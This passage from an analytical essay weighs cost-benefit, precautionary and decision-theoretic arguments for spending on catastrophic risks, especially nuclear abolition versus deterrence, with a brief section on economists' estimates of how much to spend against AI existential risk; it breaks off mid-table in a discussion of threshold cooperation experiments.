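Ord disagrees that longtermism demands too much. He says people can think extinction especially bad for other reasons, such as a duty not to break a chain of 10,000 generations. Even someone who gives future people equal weight need not demand unlimited sacrifice from people alive today, just as those who value foreigners equally do not usually think a government may impoverish its own citizens to help people abroad. Longtermists can also take account of what voters will accept. Ord's own proposal was modest. He wanted the world to raise its spending on existential risks at least a hundredfold, from less than a thousandth of a percent of world output, and perhaps to reach 1 percent in the longer term. He compared this with the $400 billion package, which is about 2 percent of one year's US output.

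They answered that they had meant only the best-known longtermist argument, which rests on the size of the future population. They agreed that other versions do not lead to extreme policies, but said that a government cannot use those versions to decide how much a measure must reduce risk per billion dollars to deserve funding. They added that the $400 billion would be spent over ten years, so the yearly cost is nearer 0.2 percent of output. Ord seems right that concern for the future does not commit anyone to extreme policies. But his 1 percent is a judgment about what would be reasonable, and he would need something like the cost-benefit test to show why it should not be half or twice as much.

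### Several catastrophes at once

A government that applies the test to one danger at a time can still make a mistake. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that it may be wrong to prevent every catastrophe even when the benefit of preventing each one exceeds its cost. Paying for large projects makes people poorer, and the poorer they are, the more each further sacrifice hurts.

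In the simplest example, people consume 1 unit today and would consume 1 unit later if there were no catastrophes. Two catastrophes are certain to happen in between unless prevented, and each would halve later consumption. Preventing either one costs 35 percent of consumption, both now and later. Welfare in each period is −1/C, where C is consumption, so a loss matters more to people who have less.

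| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption today | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Each project passes the test when considered alone, since people would give up 40 percent of consumption to prevent one of the catastrophes and doing so costs only 35 percent. Yet the best choice is to prevent exactly one, because people would give up only 60 percent to prevent both, less than the 80 percent sum of the two separate figures. The second danger also makes preventing the first more valuable, since people would give up just 33 percent if there were only one catastrophe.

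Martin and Pindyck then apply a fuller model to seven real dangers, using figures they call rough and partly speculative. Each catastrophe can happen repeatedly, and the cost of preventing it is a permanent tax on consumption. To convert deaths into lost consumption, they treat the death of some share of the population as at least five times as bad as the loss of the same share of consumption. The results depend heavily on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If someone's consumption is halved, an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable to them at a risk aversion of 2 and sixteen times as valuable at 4.

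| Catastrophe | Average frequency | Cost of prevention | Worth at risk aversion 2 | Prevent? | Worth at risk aversion 4 | Prevent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | Every 50 years | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
| Climate | Every 250 years | 4% | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | Every 25 years | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | Every 25 years | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
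| Floods | Every 6 years | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | Every 7 years | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
| Earthquakes | Every 33 years | 1% | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |

Every project in the table is worth more than it costs, but society should not undertake all seven at either level of risk aversion. Greater risk aversion favors averting the climate catastrophe, which is rare and very destructive, over averting smaller, more frequent ones. A government has to compare combinations of projects rather than start with the best project and work down the list, because the best single project may not belong to the best combination.

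The list does not include nuclear war between states, but the model's results on partial measures apply directly to it. In the model, halving a danger is always worth more than half as much to society as ending it. With the figures for the mega-virus and a risk aversion of 4, society would give up 31 percent of consumption to eliminate the danger and about 21 percent to halve its frequency.

Whether partial prevention is the best choice depends on how its cost rises. If two small reductions cost the same as one large reduction of their combined size, a government should usually either eliminate a danger or leave it alone, and partly reduce at most one. If the first reductions are almost free and the last ones prohibitively expensive, it should partly reduce every danger. Nuclear risk looks closer to the second case, since a hotline is cheap and abolition would require every nuclear-armed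 state to give up its weapons.

The ordinary test still works for small programs. The $400 billion package would cost about 0.2 percent of US output a year, too little to make Americans noticeably poorer. The problem arises when a single danger seems to justify spending a tenth of national output, or when many small programs together cost that much.

### A second application, to AI

Economists have reached figures that large for the risk from advanced AI. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the usual value of $10 million per life, which makes avoiding a 1 percent risk of death worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than average US output per person, about $85,000 a year. Jones compares this with COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, though he does not claim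 that this was the right amount.

Because the spending may not work, Jones also includes its effectiveness. If s is the share of output that goes to reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is about 180 times yearly consumption for an average American. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8 percent of output.

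His full model gives a much higher figure. It assumes a 1 percent chance of extinction after ten years, half of which no amount of money can remove. Spending a whole year's output would eliminate half of the rest. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. This counts only people now alive. Counting an equal number of future people as well raises the figure to 29.5 percent.

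Nobody knows the true values, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The best share of output to spend averaged 8.1 percent, and it was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. If spending is one-fifth as effective as in the main case, the best share falls from 15.8 percent to zero. The average is therefore less conclusive than it seems, and research on whether safety spending works could be very valuable before anyone commits a tenth of the economy.

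Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that society should be willing to pay at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even if the risk is as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimates. They assume the payment guarantees a good outcome, so their figure is the most that complete safety would be worth. It does not show that spending the money would achieve it.

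Jones notes that his framework would also suit asteroids or climate change. It suits nuclear war less well. A government can buy more telescopes or more safety research, but many measures that might prevent a nuclear war depend on a rival's agreement, which extra spending may not secure.

### Where the method goes wrong

Most measurements of the value of a statistical life involve risks of around 1 in 10,000, and the value may not hold for much larger ones. At $10 million a life, a person would pay $1 million to avoid a 10 percent chance of death. Most people do not have $1 million, so the amount they would pay per unit of risk avoided has to fall as the risk grows. Yet most people would not accept certain death for any sum. Multiplying the risk by a fixed value per life can therefore overstate what people would pay to remove a large danger and greatly understate what they would demand to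 accept one. Beyond some point the calculation may give no finite answer, a problem described by the economist Martin Weitzman's dismal theorem.

The formula also treats 330 million deaths at once as equivalent to 330 million separate fatal accidents, and leaves out the collapse of the society the survivors would live in. Shulman and Thornley suggest a higher value for deaths in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic than for deaths on the road, much as the US Environmental Protection Agency has recommended a higher value for deaths from cancer.

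A larger omission is the benefit to people outside the country doing the analysis. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so valuing every life equally would make the benefit of preventing a global catastrophe about 27 times as large. Counting only American deaths would also give little value to preventing a nuclear war in South Asia, unless smoke from the war caused famine in the United States. Countries can partly correct for this by acting together. In an example from Shulman and Thornley, a $1 trillion measure lowers the global risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it would cost the United States more than it was worth to Americans, but a group of countries could sensibly share the cost.

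Discounting can make people not yet born disappear from the calculation. A life saved a century from now counts for about 1/870 as much as a life saved today at a discount rate of 7 percent a year, and about a seventh as much at 2 percent. For a danger that may persist for generations, the choice between those rates can matter more than a tenfold disagreement about its probability.

For nuclear weapons, the most serious mistake may be to forget that a measure can also raise the risk. The formula uses the net change in probability. Taking missiles off alert could prevent a launch after a false alarm, but it might also tempt an enemy to strike first in a crisis. Suppose analysts see a 60 percent chance that a measure would lower the probability of war by 0.1 percentage points and a 40 percent chance that it would raise it by the same amount. The expected reduction is 0.02 percentage points,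 a fifth of what the measure's supporters would claim.

### What US agencies have to do

Since the Reagan administration, executive orders have required US agencies to analyze the costs and benefits of major regulations. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gives detailed instructions in Circular A-4. The 2003 version had no separate discussion of catastrophic risk, and Phillips-Robins proposed adding one in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (2022). He wanted agencies to quantify the costs and benefits of policies on extreme risks, and to explain their reasoning in words wherever the result depended on a tiny probability of an enormous loss. He preferred this to the precautionary principle, which calls for action even without proof of harm, because he thought it gave agencies too little guidance.

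His proposal would also have discouraged agencies from ignoring a danger just because its probability fell below some cutoff. The Supreme Court has allowed agencies, in some circumstances, to treat small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero. When he wrote, he knew of no regulation whose public cost-benefit assessment tried to value preventing a pandemic or a bioterrorist attack.

In November 2023, OMB revised Circular A-4 to lower the discount rate to 2 percent and explain when agencies could consider effects outside the United States, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. Both changes would tend to raise the value agencies place on preventing a global catastrophe. During consultation on the draft, LawAI, a legal research group, had asked OMB to extend the analysis to catastrophic and existential risks,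 including those far in the future.

The revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024, but OMB rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 circular, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. This restored the instruction to use discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. The circular covers only formal rulemaking by agencies, so it does not require a cost-benefit analysis when a president negotiates a treaty or changes the alert status of nuclear missiles.

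## Testing the claim that any cost is justified

Cost-benefit analysis always sets some limit on what is worth spending to prevent a catastrophe. But several writers have argued that governments should remove the worst dangers whatever the cost. Their arguments start from different premises, so refuting one may not refute the others.

### Extinction as an unlimited loss

The journalist Jonathan Schell (1982), in *The Fate of the Earth*, made the best-known of these arguments. It runs roughly as follows.

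1. A full-scale nuclear war might cause human extinction.
2. Extinction would be an infinite loss, because every human purpose would end with it.
3. As he put it, "a fraction of infinity is still infinity", so even a small chance of extinction is morally the same as a certainty.
4. Humanity therefore has no right to gamble, and must act without delay to withdraw the threat.

The first premise is modest, since Schell accepted that a nuclear war might never happen and that humanity might well survive one. His evidence was largely about the ozone layer. A 1975 report by the National Academy of Sciences estimated that a large war could destroy up to 70 percent of the layer over the Northern Hemisphere, enough to cause incapacitating sunburn in ten minutes. Schell feared that the extra ultraviolet light would blind animals worldwide. Martin replied in *The fate of extinction arguments* that the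 case for a significant chance of extinction was unsound. This reply alone cannot defeat the argument, because the third step requires only a chance above zero.

The third step causes more trouble, because if a tiny chance of extinction is as bad as a certainty, reducing the chance achieves nothing. Schell imagined a council that destroys every nuclear weapon, then the factories, then the factories that make the factories, and finally the blueprints. He concluded that states could still rebuild everything within a few decades, because they would still know the physics. Abolition would therefore leave some chance of extinction, which by his reasoning would be as bad as the present danger.

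In the preprint *Nuclear Disarmament*, Nelson (2009) sets out the same difficulty with a simple model. If a nuclear catastrophe counts as an infinite loss and could happen with or without disarmament, both options have an infinite expected loss, so the calculation cannot rank them. As one solution, he suggests preferring the option with the longer expected time before a catastrophe. But then probabilities matter again, and someone has to show that disarmament would lower the probability of catastrophe. Every other consideration would also become a tie-breaker, so a government that followed this rule strictly would accept any number of conventional wars to delay the expected date of a nuclear catastrophe even slightly.

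In his book *Nuclear Ethics* (1986), Joseph Nye objected to the second premise. According to Kirkus Reviews, he argued that a society that makes survival its absolute value is likely to get survival and little else. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (2023), Nye holds that we owe future generations roughly equal access to important values such as life and liberty, which requires a high chance of survival but not the absence of all risk. He also doubts that anyone can add up the interests of people who will live 8,000 years from now. In his view, a country that disarmed alone might embolden aggressors and end up both conquered and destroyed. He would accept deterrence under certain conditions, including that states never treat nuclear weapons as normal weapons and that they rely on them less over time. He still supports abolition as a long-term goal.

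In *The Myth of “Just” Nuclear Deterrence*, Rohlfing (2023) answers that no state can meet those conditions. To make a nuclear threat credible, a state must plan for nuclear use, build the forces and rehearse launching them, which is how armed forces treat normal weapons. Officials have resisted making deep cuts, promising not to use nuclear weapons first or taking missiles off alert because they think such steps weaken the threat. She adds that deterrence was never meant to prevent a war that starts by accident or false warning. She considers such a war as likely as a deliberate attack, but gives no estimate to support this.

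Rohlfing also says that abolitionists want to remove the risk that civilization collapses, not all risk. She proposes as a design principle that no failure of a security system should be able to cause such a collapse. This standard is easier to apply than Schell's, because it limits the size of the harm and analysts can study how much harm a given arsenal could do. But it does not clearly require abolition, since a world with a few dozen warheads might meet it if the lower estimates of soot are right.

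Schell may have moved in this direction himself. In *The Abolition* (1984), he proposed freezing the political status quo, which a reviewer in The New York Review of Books read as leaving the world in a state of nuclear deterrence. The reviewer complained that this new answer nearly negated the first book.

### Whether the threat itself is wrong

Another argument against deterrence does not depend on probabilities. Nye quotes Schell's claim that we incur the guilt of extinguishing our species "merely by preparing to do the deed". The reasoning is that a nuclear attack on millions of innocent people would be wrong, that it is wrong to intend to do something wrong, and that deterrence requires intending such an attack. By this reasoning, a state should give up its nuclear weapons even if they have kept the peace.

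The philosopher Gregory Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, rejects the premise about intentions. He imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. Once an attack had destroyed the nation, retaliation would punish the leaders responsible and keep them from dominating the postwar world, but it would still be wrong because it would kill millions of innocent people and might wipe out humanity. Yet forming the intention would very likely prevent the attack, and then the nation would never retaliate. An intention usually matters only because it leads to the act, but this one affects what the enemy does. Kavka assumes that when a very large number of lives, or something comparable, is at stake, the consequences should override other moral considerations, even if nobody can calculate expected values. He limits this to cases where the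 aim is to prevent a grave and unjust harm and the risk of having to do something evil is small.

He admits that few real situations fit his description, since a state could often bluff. His definition also assumes that a comparison of the harms favors deterrence, which abolitionists dispute. So he does not show that deterrence is right. But if he is correct about intentions, its opponents cannot condemn it without comparing it with the alternatives.

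### Choosing between two disasters

Such a comparison has to include the dangers of disarming. McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, observed that opponents of nuclear weapons tended to fear nuclear war more than they feared the Soviet Union, while supporters feared the Soviets more. Each side stressed the danger it feared more and played down the other.

In *Nuclear Disarmament as a Moral Certainty* (1985), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued for disarmament without relying on an estimate of the risk. His premises are that nobody can reliably estimate the chance that deterrence will fail, that governments should not gamble on unreliable odds when the stakes are so high, and that disarmament can make the worst outcome impossible rather than unlikely. The last premise is the weak one, because a country that disarms alone rules out a nuclear exchange with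 its rival, but the rival could still attack it. If every nuclear-armed state disarmed, any of them might rearm.

Kavka also thought the odds too uncertain for an ordinary calculation, but he came to the opposite conclusion, that deterrence was permissible. He described a superpower as choosing between a smaller risk of nuclear war and a larger risk of domination by its rival, which he considered a lesser disaster. He relied on his disaster avoidance principle, which applies when a government can rank the probabilities but cannot put numbers on them. The government should choose the option with the lowest chance of any disaster, provided that the disasters are roughly comparable and the difference in probability is not trivial.

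Much depends on whether the disasters are comparably bad. Suppose that deterrence carries a 20 percent chance of nuclear war and disarmament a 50 percent chance of domination. Kavka's rule favors deterrence, but deterrence has the lower expected loss only if domination is more than 40 percent as bad as nuclear war. Many people would not consider domination that bad if the war killed billions, especially since domination might one day end.

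In *Why a nuclear weapons ban would threaten, not save, humanity*, Kallenborn (2024) argues that quick and complete abolition would bring back the risk of long wars between the great powers, which could threaten humanity in ways other than domination. Such a war could destroy the institutions through which states cooperate on pandemics, climate change and AI, as well as useful facilities such as the Californian base from which NASA launched its asteroid-deflection test in 2021. Governments fighting for survival would rush to develop dangerous technologies. They would also rebuild their nuclear arsenals, without the crisis communications and protected forces that make existing arsenals less likely to be used.

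An example with invented figures shows how much the decision rule matters. In it, a conventional war between great powers kills 50 million people.

| | With nuclear weapons | After abolition |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Annual chance of conventional great-power war | 0.1% | 1% |
| Annual chance of either | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Expected deaths a year if a nuclear war kills 1 billion | 5.05 million | 1.5 million |
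| Expected deaths a year if a nuclear war kills 50 million | 300,000 | 550,000 |

Someone who wants the lowest chance of any disaster would keep the weapons, while someone who wants the fewest expected deaths would abolish them only if a nuclear war would kill more than about 112 million people. Goodin's approach doesn't settle the choice, because nuclear war remains possible whether the weapons are kept or abolished.

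Kallenborn's case depends most on the risk of conventional war rising from 0.1 to 1 percent, but he offers little evidence for any increase. His main example is that Russian nuclear threats have kept NATO from fighting in Ukraine. In a comment on the article, John Loretz objected that Kallenborn had taken it on faith that deterrence works and that abolition would lead to conventional war.

Still, a small effect could be enough if the aim is to avoid extinction or permanent collapse. On Ord's figures for the coming century, a 1% relative increase in the combined risk from AI and engineered pandemics would outweigh eliminating the risk from nuclear war. But a nuclear war would also destroy institutions and distract governments from other dangers, so the argument also counts against keeping the weapons. Kallenborn himself supports smaller arsenals and measures to reduce the risk of war, and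 he considers a massive nuclear war the most likely existential danger in the near term.

### What precaution requires

The precautionary principle does not wait for proof, so it can seem a simpler way to justify a total response. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, accepts weak versions of it, such as the one in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which holds only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. He objects to the strong version, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

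Sunstein objects that a rule against every possible harm forbids every option, including doing nothing. The United States proposed to cut the permitted level of arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion, at a cost of more than $200 million a year. The change might have saved more than 100 lives a year or as few as six. But expensive regulations may also cause deaths by making people poorer. Estimates range from one death for every $7 million spent to one for every $50 million, and at the first rate the new limit would cause nearly 30 deaths a year. Sunstein does not endorse any of these figures, but uses them to show that a person who must avoid every possible harm could neither adopt the new limit nor reject it.

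He suggests that people think the principle gives guidance because they look at one danger and overlook the others. They notice losses caused by a change more than benefits they never receive, and they focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect its probability. A strong precautionary rule also cannot settle the debate over abolition, because Rohlfing would end deterrence to protect civilization and Kallenborn would keep it for the same reason.

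Sunstein later proposed a version of the precautionary principle for catastrophes alone, which he developed in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). Under it, governments should pay special attention to catastrophic risks even when they are unlikely, and count the social disruption that follows a disaster as well as the immediate deaths. They should also consider the cost of prevention and any new risks it creates. The principle in this form supports a strong response to nuclear danger, but no longer supports the claim that cost is irrelevant.

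Some defenders of precaution rely on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls it a terrible idea for regulation in general. He thinks it can make sense in special cases, such as when officials cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes and some are catastrophic. Even then, he sees a problem with applying it if removing the danger would impose very high costs or give up very large benefits.

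The philosopher Stephen Gardiner had already limited maximin to cases that meet three conditions from John Rawls in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the other options have outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic, so that people cannot justify a policy by imagining a far-fetched disaster.

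Abolition has trouble meeting these conditions. Many people in countries with dangerous neighbors care a great deal about what they believe deterrence gives them, including their independence. Maximin also can choose between two options only if one has a clearly better worst outcome. If abolition could lead to a race to rearm and then a nuclear war, its worst outcome might be about as bad as that of deterrence.

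Henry Shue's test in *Deadly Delays, Saving Opportunities* (2010), which he devised for climate change, does not require a probability either. It calls for prompt action when the possible loss is massive, people understand how it would happen and can see that the conditions for it are developing, and the cost of prevention is not excessive. He judges cost against both the possible loss and other important demands on the same resources.

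Nuclear war easily meets the first two conditions, since launch procedures exist and false alarms have happened, even if the amount of soot is uncertain. A crisis hotline clearly meets Shue's condition on cost. Whether abolition does depends on the wars and domination that might follow, which could be a far greater burden than the money spent.

### When the expected loss has no limit

Weitzman reached an unlimited figure without assuming that extinction is an infinite loss. His dismal theorem, published in a 2009 paper on climate change, depends on how fast extreme losses become less likely compared with how fast they grow.

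If a catastrophe left people x times poorer, an extra dollar would be worth x² times as much to them as it is now, assuming a risk aversion of 2. The value today of a guaranteed dollar in that future is the average of its values across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The table compares a thin-tailed distribution, in which extreme losses quickly become very unlikely, with a fat-tailed one, in which they do not.

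| Times poorer | Value of an extra dollar | Thin tail: chance | Chance × value | Fat tail: chance | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |

With the thin tail, each row adds a tenth as much as the one before, so the sum stays small, but with the fat tail each row adds ten times as much and the sum grows without limit. It would still grow without limit if every chance in the fat-tailed column were a million times smaller, because later rows would still add more than earlier ones.

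In general, suppose that the chance of becoming more than x times poorer is x^(−k), and let η stand for risk aversion. The average value of the guaranteed dollar is

∫ x^η × k x^(−k−1) dx, taken from x = 1 to infinity.

This equals k / (k − η) if k is greater than η, and is infinite otherwise. People who valued a future dollar infinitely would give up nearly everything today to provide one.

Weitzman thought tails are fat because evidence is limited. With few observations, nobody can rule out that the world varies much more than it has so far. Allowing for this makes extreme outcomes more likely than a bell curve suggests.

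William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of distribution, but that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people approach having nothing. Robert Pindyck argued in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that an unlimited value makes little sense. If the value has a ceiling, the justified spending is finite even with a fat tail. Depending on the ceiling, a thin-tailed risk can even justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

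A ceiling on the value of a dollar makes the fat-tailed sum finite, but choosing the ceiling is difficult. If the value in the table stops rising once people are 100 times poorer, the sum is about 121, and if it stops at 1,000 times poorer, the sum is about 1,221. The result depends mostly on this choice, which amounts to deciding how bad the end of civilization would be.

Even without a ceiling, the theorem would not show that a government should abolish nuclear weapons. It concerns the value of a dollar certain to reach people after the catastrophe, and no policy can guarantee that. Money spent on prevention helps only if it makes the extreme outcomes less likely. If abolition also has a fat tail, the expected loss is infinite with or without abolition, which is the problem Nelson found in the extinction argument.

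### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Ignoring very small probabilities to avoid these difficulties would create another problem, as Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. Suppose that a program is certain to save a million lives, and that officials can repeatedly exchange it for one that would save ten times as many but is only 99 percent as likely to work. Each exchange looks good, but after 2,000 of them, the chance of saving anyone is about 1 in 540 million.

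If the officials accept every exchange, they give up the certainty of saving a million lives for almost no chance of saving anyone. If they stop at some point, they must hold that a slightly smaller chance of success can outweigh any increase in the number of lives saved. They could also hold that each program is better than the one before it but that the last is not better than the first, which makes it hard to choose consistently. Beckstead and Thomas find that every theory has to accept one of these consequences.

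Shulman and Thornley are reacting to the first when they complain that longtermist arguments demand too much. The paradox matters less for nuclear war itself. If the risk is anywhere near 1 percent a year, ordinary reasoning about expected loss already supports a large effort. The paradox becomes serious only when the case for abolition rests on a very small chance of extinction.

### When a total response follows

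Removing a danger altogether is easiest to justify when doing so creates no other danger of similar size. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course for Earth, deflecting it would cost money and carry some risk of error, but few people would settle for halving the chance of impact. Removal also makes more sense when partial measures would leave enough risk to justify the extra cost. The transition matters too, because its dangers may outweigh the safety eventually gained.

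Nelson's model puts the last condition into numbers for nuclear weapons. Let a be the annual chance of a nuclear catastrophe while states are armed, d the annual chance after they disarm, and T the chance that disarming itself causes one. Disarmament gives a longer expected time before a catastrophe if

a > d + a × T.

Suppose that a is 1 percent, d is 0.2 percent and T is 10 percent. The expected time is 100 years if states stay armed and 0.9 / 0.002, or 450 years, if they disarm. But if T were 50 percent and d were 0.6 percent, disarming would reduce the expected time to about 83 years, even though the disarmed world would be safer once it existed.

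Nelson also considers a nuclear catastrophe with a finite cost, discounted at a rate of r a year. If conventional wars do no more damage after disarmament than before it, disarming is the better choice when

a > d + r × T.

With the original figures, the right-hand side is 0.5 percent at a discount rate of 3 percent, so disarmament is better, but 1.2 percent at a discount rate of 10 percent, so keeping the weapons is better. The discount rate matters because the danger of disarming comes early and the benefit arrives over centuries. Someone who weighs distant generations equally with the present one therefore needs only to believe that a disarmed world would be safer to favor disarmament, while someone who cares mainly about the next few decades must also believe that the transition would be safe.

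Unilateral disarmament does badly on this test, because the other states' weapons would remain and the disarmed state might become easier to attack. Sudden abolition by everyone has a high T, since states would have had no time to become confident that their rivals had complied. Gradual abolition with strict verification could pass. Rohlfing proposes a legal ban backed by controls on technology that has both civilian and military uses, and she argues that the technical means to monitor the ban exist now but did not seventy years ago.

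The formula leaves out any rise in conventional war, so a government would also have to show that removing nuclear weapons would save more lives than additional wars would take. There are currently no good estimates of d or T. Cheaper steps could lower both values before any state gives up its last weapon, by making hidden warheads easier to find and disputes between the great powers easier to settle.

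## Checking whether a partial measure gives partial safety

Doing half as much about a danger makes sense only if it removes a worthwhile share of the risk. That depends on how the probability of the catastrophe, p, changes as governments do more. Let e be their effort as a share of the most they could do, from 0 to 1, and let p0 be the probability if they do nothing. The risk might fall steadily, so that p = p0(1 − e). It might fall quickly at first and then more slowly, as in p = p0·exp(−3e). Or it might be a threshold risk, which hardly falls until effort passes a certain level. In the table, the threshold risk stays at p0 until e reaches 0.9, then drops to zero.

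| Share of full effort | Fall in risk if steady | Fall in risk if diminishing | Fall in risk with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 26% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 78% | 0% |
| 90% | 90% | 93% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

Suppose the expected loss is $100 billion a year, full effort would also cost $100 billion a year, and cost is proportional to effort. Spending $50 billion then prevents $50 billion of expected loss if the risk falls steadily, $78 billion if returns diminish, and nothing if effort has no effect below a threshold of 90 percent. With diminishing returns, the government should stop at 37 percent of full effort, which removes two-thirds of the risk, because each further dollar would prevent less than a dollar of loss. With the threshold, it should spend either $90 billion or nothing.

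Governments seldom know where a threshold lies, so a partial measure can still lower the risk. A flood wall that turns out to be a meter too low is nearly useless, but nobody knows how high the next flood will be, so each extra meter lowers the chance that water will come over the top. If a threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between no effort and full effort, half the effort has a 50 percent chance of being enough. On average, the risk then falls steadily as effort increases, even though in any single case the measure either works or fails.

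### Whose effort counts

These curves treat effort as a single quantity, but several governments usually contribute, and their efforts can combine in different ways. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished cases in which the result depends on the total effort, the smallest effort or the largest. Limiting climate change depends on the total effort, since a ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from. The risk that terrorists will steal nuclear material depends largely on the smallest effort, because thieves need only one badly guarded store. Deflecting an asteroid depends on the largest effort, since one successful mission is enough.

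Suppose three countries put 90, 90 and 20 units of effort into securing their nuclear material. Ten more units from one of the stronger countries would raise the total by 5 percent, but thieves who can choose their target could still steal from the weakest country just as easily. A country that has already secured its own material may therefore gain more by paying for locks and guards abroad, as the United States did in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed.

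Nuclear war partly fits more than one of these categories. The amount of smoke would depend on how many cities burned across all the countries attacked, but a false alarm in the country with the worst warning system could be enough to start the war.

### Experiments with a known threshold

Researchers have used games with real money to test whether groups will together contribute enough to reach a threshold. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes a game in which each member of a group of six received €40. In each of ten rounds, players put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, which had to reach €120. If it did, they kept whatever they had not contributed. If it fell short, they lost their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the version of the game.

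Most groups missed the target. Even at a 90 percent risk, only about half reached it, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated this version as a baseline. Groups did worse at the lower risks.

Failing was reasonable when the risk was 10 percent, however. Players who gave a fair share of €20 kept the other €20 if their group succeeded. If nobody gave anything, each player had a 90 percent chance of keeping €40, worth €36 on average, so players would have been paying €20 to prevent an expected loss of €4. Giving nothing was worth an average of €20 when the risk was 50 percent and only €4 when it was 90 percent.

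So the experiment doesn't show that people ignore unlikely disasters. It also doesn't show what they would do about an unlikely disaster far larger than the cost of preventing it, because nobody could lose more than €40. Spending €20 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing €10,000 would be worthwhile, but the game didn't test whether groups would do it. Over a decade, an annual risk of 1 percent resembles the version of the game in which cooperation is least worthwhile, but over a century the risk is large enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

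*Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* (Vriens, Szekely and colleagues, 2024) reports on a longer game, run in Spain with 286 players in 2018 and again with 293 in June 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Each day for 28 days, players received 100 points and joined a new group of six. If the group contributed fewer than 300 points, its members risked losing everything they had kept. The risk was 90 percent for half of the period and 60 percent for the other half. In the first run, people contributed more when the risk was higher. Their contributions rose immediately when the risk increased but fell slowly when it decreased, and the researchers attribute the slow fall to social norms formed under the higher risk. Contributions in 2020 were similar, so the pandemic had little effect on cooperation in the game.

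*Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?* (Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2016) shows mathematically that a sharp threshold can make cooperation easier. In one of its models, without a sharp threshold, the risk of losing everything starts at 100 percent and falls steadily as players contribute, reaching zero only when they all give everything they have. The group does best if each player gives half. But each player pays the full cost of a contribution and gets only part of the benefit, so self-interested players give less. With two players, each would give a third of their money. With nine, the number of nuclear-armed states, each would give a tenth, leaving the risk at 90 percent.

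If the risk instead stays high until contributions average half of everyone's money and then drops to zero, giving half can be stable for any number of players, because a player who gives even slightly less exposes the whole group, including himself, to the loss. With this threshold, the risk has to be at least 50 percent for giving half to be stable, which fits the poor results in the low-risk versions of Milinski's game.

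### Experiments with an unknown threshold

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested what happens when nobody knows exactly where the threshold is. The experiment put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and each member received €0.05 for every chip the group contributed. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost €15. Before contributing, the students each proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but the pledges were not binding.

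In some versions the threshold was 150 chips. In others, a spinning wheel set it anywhere from 100 to 200 after the students had contributed. The researchers also varied whether the loss was exactly €15 or somewhere between €10 and €20.

| Threshold | Loss per player | Chips pledged, group average | Chips contributed, group average | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
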